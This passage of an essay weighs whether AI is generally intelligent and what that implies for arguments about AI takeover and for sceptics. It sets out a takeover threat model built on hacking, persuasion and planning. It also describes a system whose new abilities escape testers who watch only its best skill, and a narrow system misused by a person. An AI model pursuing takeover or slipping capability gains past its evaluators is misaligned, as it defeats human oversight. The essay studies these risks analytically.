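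Dropping the idea of general intelligence does more damage to arguments that AI systems might take control from people. Suppose a takeover would require hacking, persuasion and long-term planning, and that AI has a 50% chance (an invented figure) of becoming good enough at each within ten years. The chance of all three is 12.5% if they are independent, but 50% if a single cause, such as general intelligence, would produce all of them or none. A writer who stops relying on a common cause therefore has to accept a lower probability or find other evidence that the abilities will arrive together.

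A list of abilities can also miss the dangerous one. Armstrong noted in the discussion that a narrow system gets to try one thing, while a general one can search many approaches and may find one that nobody thought to test for. In *Another type of intelligence explosion*, he warned about a system that is already brilliant in one field and suddenly gains modest abilities in others. Testers who watched only its best skill would miss the change. A commenter proposed regularly giving every system simple tests in many fields, which would at least catch gains in those fields.

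Another commenter doubted that narrow systems could threaten humanity. They argued that a machine with no concept of minds, or of its own existence, can't defend its goals against people who want to change them, and that a program that translates a thousand languages won't start building nuclear weapons to translate more pages. This is a good objection to the idea that a narrow system could take over by itself, but it is much weaker if someone who understands people is using the system.

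### The same standard for sceptics

Sceptics who find it obvious that AI isn't generally intelligent are also making a comparison, and their comparison needs the same kinds of evidence. When Chollet wrote in 2017 that AI systems were extremely specialised, his examples were playing Go and classifying images, and he was right about those. The same statement about the language models of 2026 would be wrong. A sceptic can still argue that people are broader, but now has to say which tasks count and how much weight each should get.

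The Conversation's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, from February 2026, calls these comparisons a "category error", because human intelligence comes from cooperation, diversity and shared meaning. It concludes that the idea of AI surpassing human intelligence is more hype than insight. But if we can't compare the two, we also can't say that AI is behind. And an AI system that doesn't take part in human society in this way might still be able to shut down a power station.

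Other sceptics argue from how little intelligence seems to matter among people. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. This is reasonable evidence about the value of being somewhat cleverer than other people, but weak evidence about much larger differences, for the same reason that correlations within a species can't explain the gap between species.

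A sceptic may instead claim that AI lacks some essential ingredient of intelligence. This causal claim becomes testable if the sceptic predicts which tasks a system will fail without that ingredient. ARC-AGI-3 was a good test of the claim that AI couldn't learn unfamiliar games efficiently, and GPT-6 Astra's results should have changed the minds of those who believed it. To establish that no AI system could ever be generally intelligent, the sceptic would also have to show that every possible design would lack the ingredient and that nothing else could replace it.

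Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful sceptics. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to their work, quotes them as saying that seeing AI as a humanlike intelligence is neither accurate nor useful for understanding its effects on society. They expect AI to spread slowly and unevenly, as earlier technologies did. We can check that forecast against how quickly companies and governments change the way they work, without first deciding whether AI is generally intelligent.
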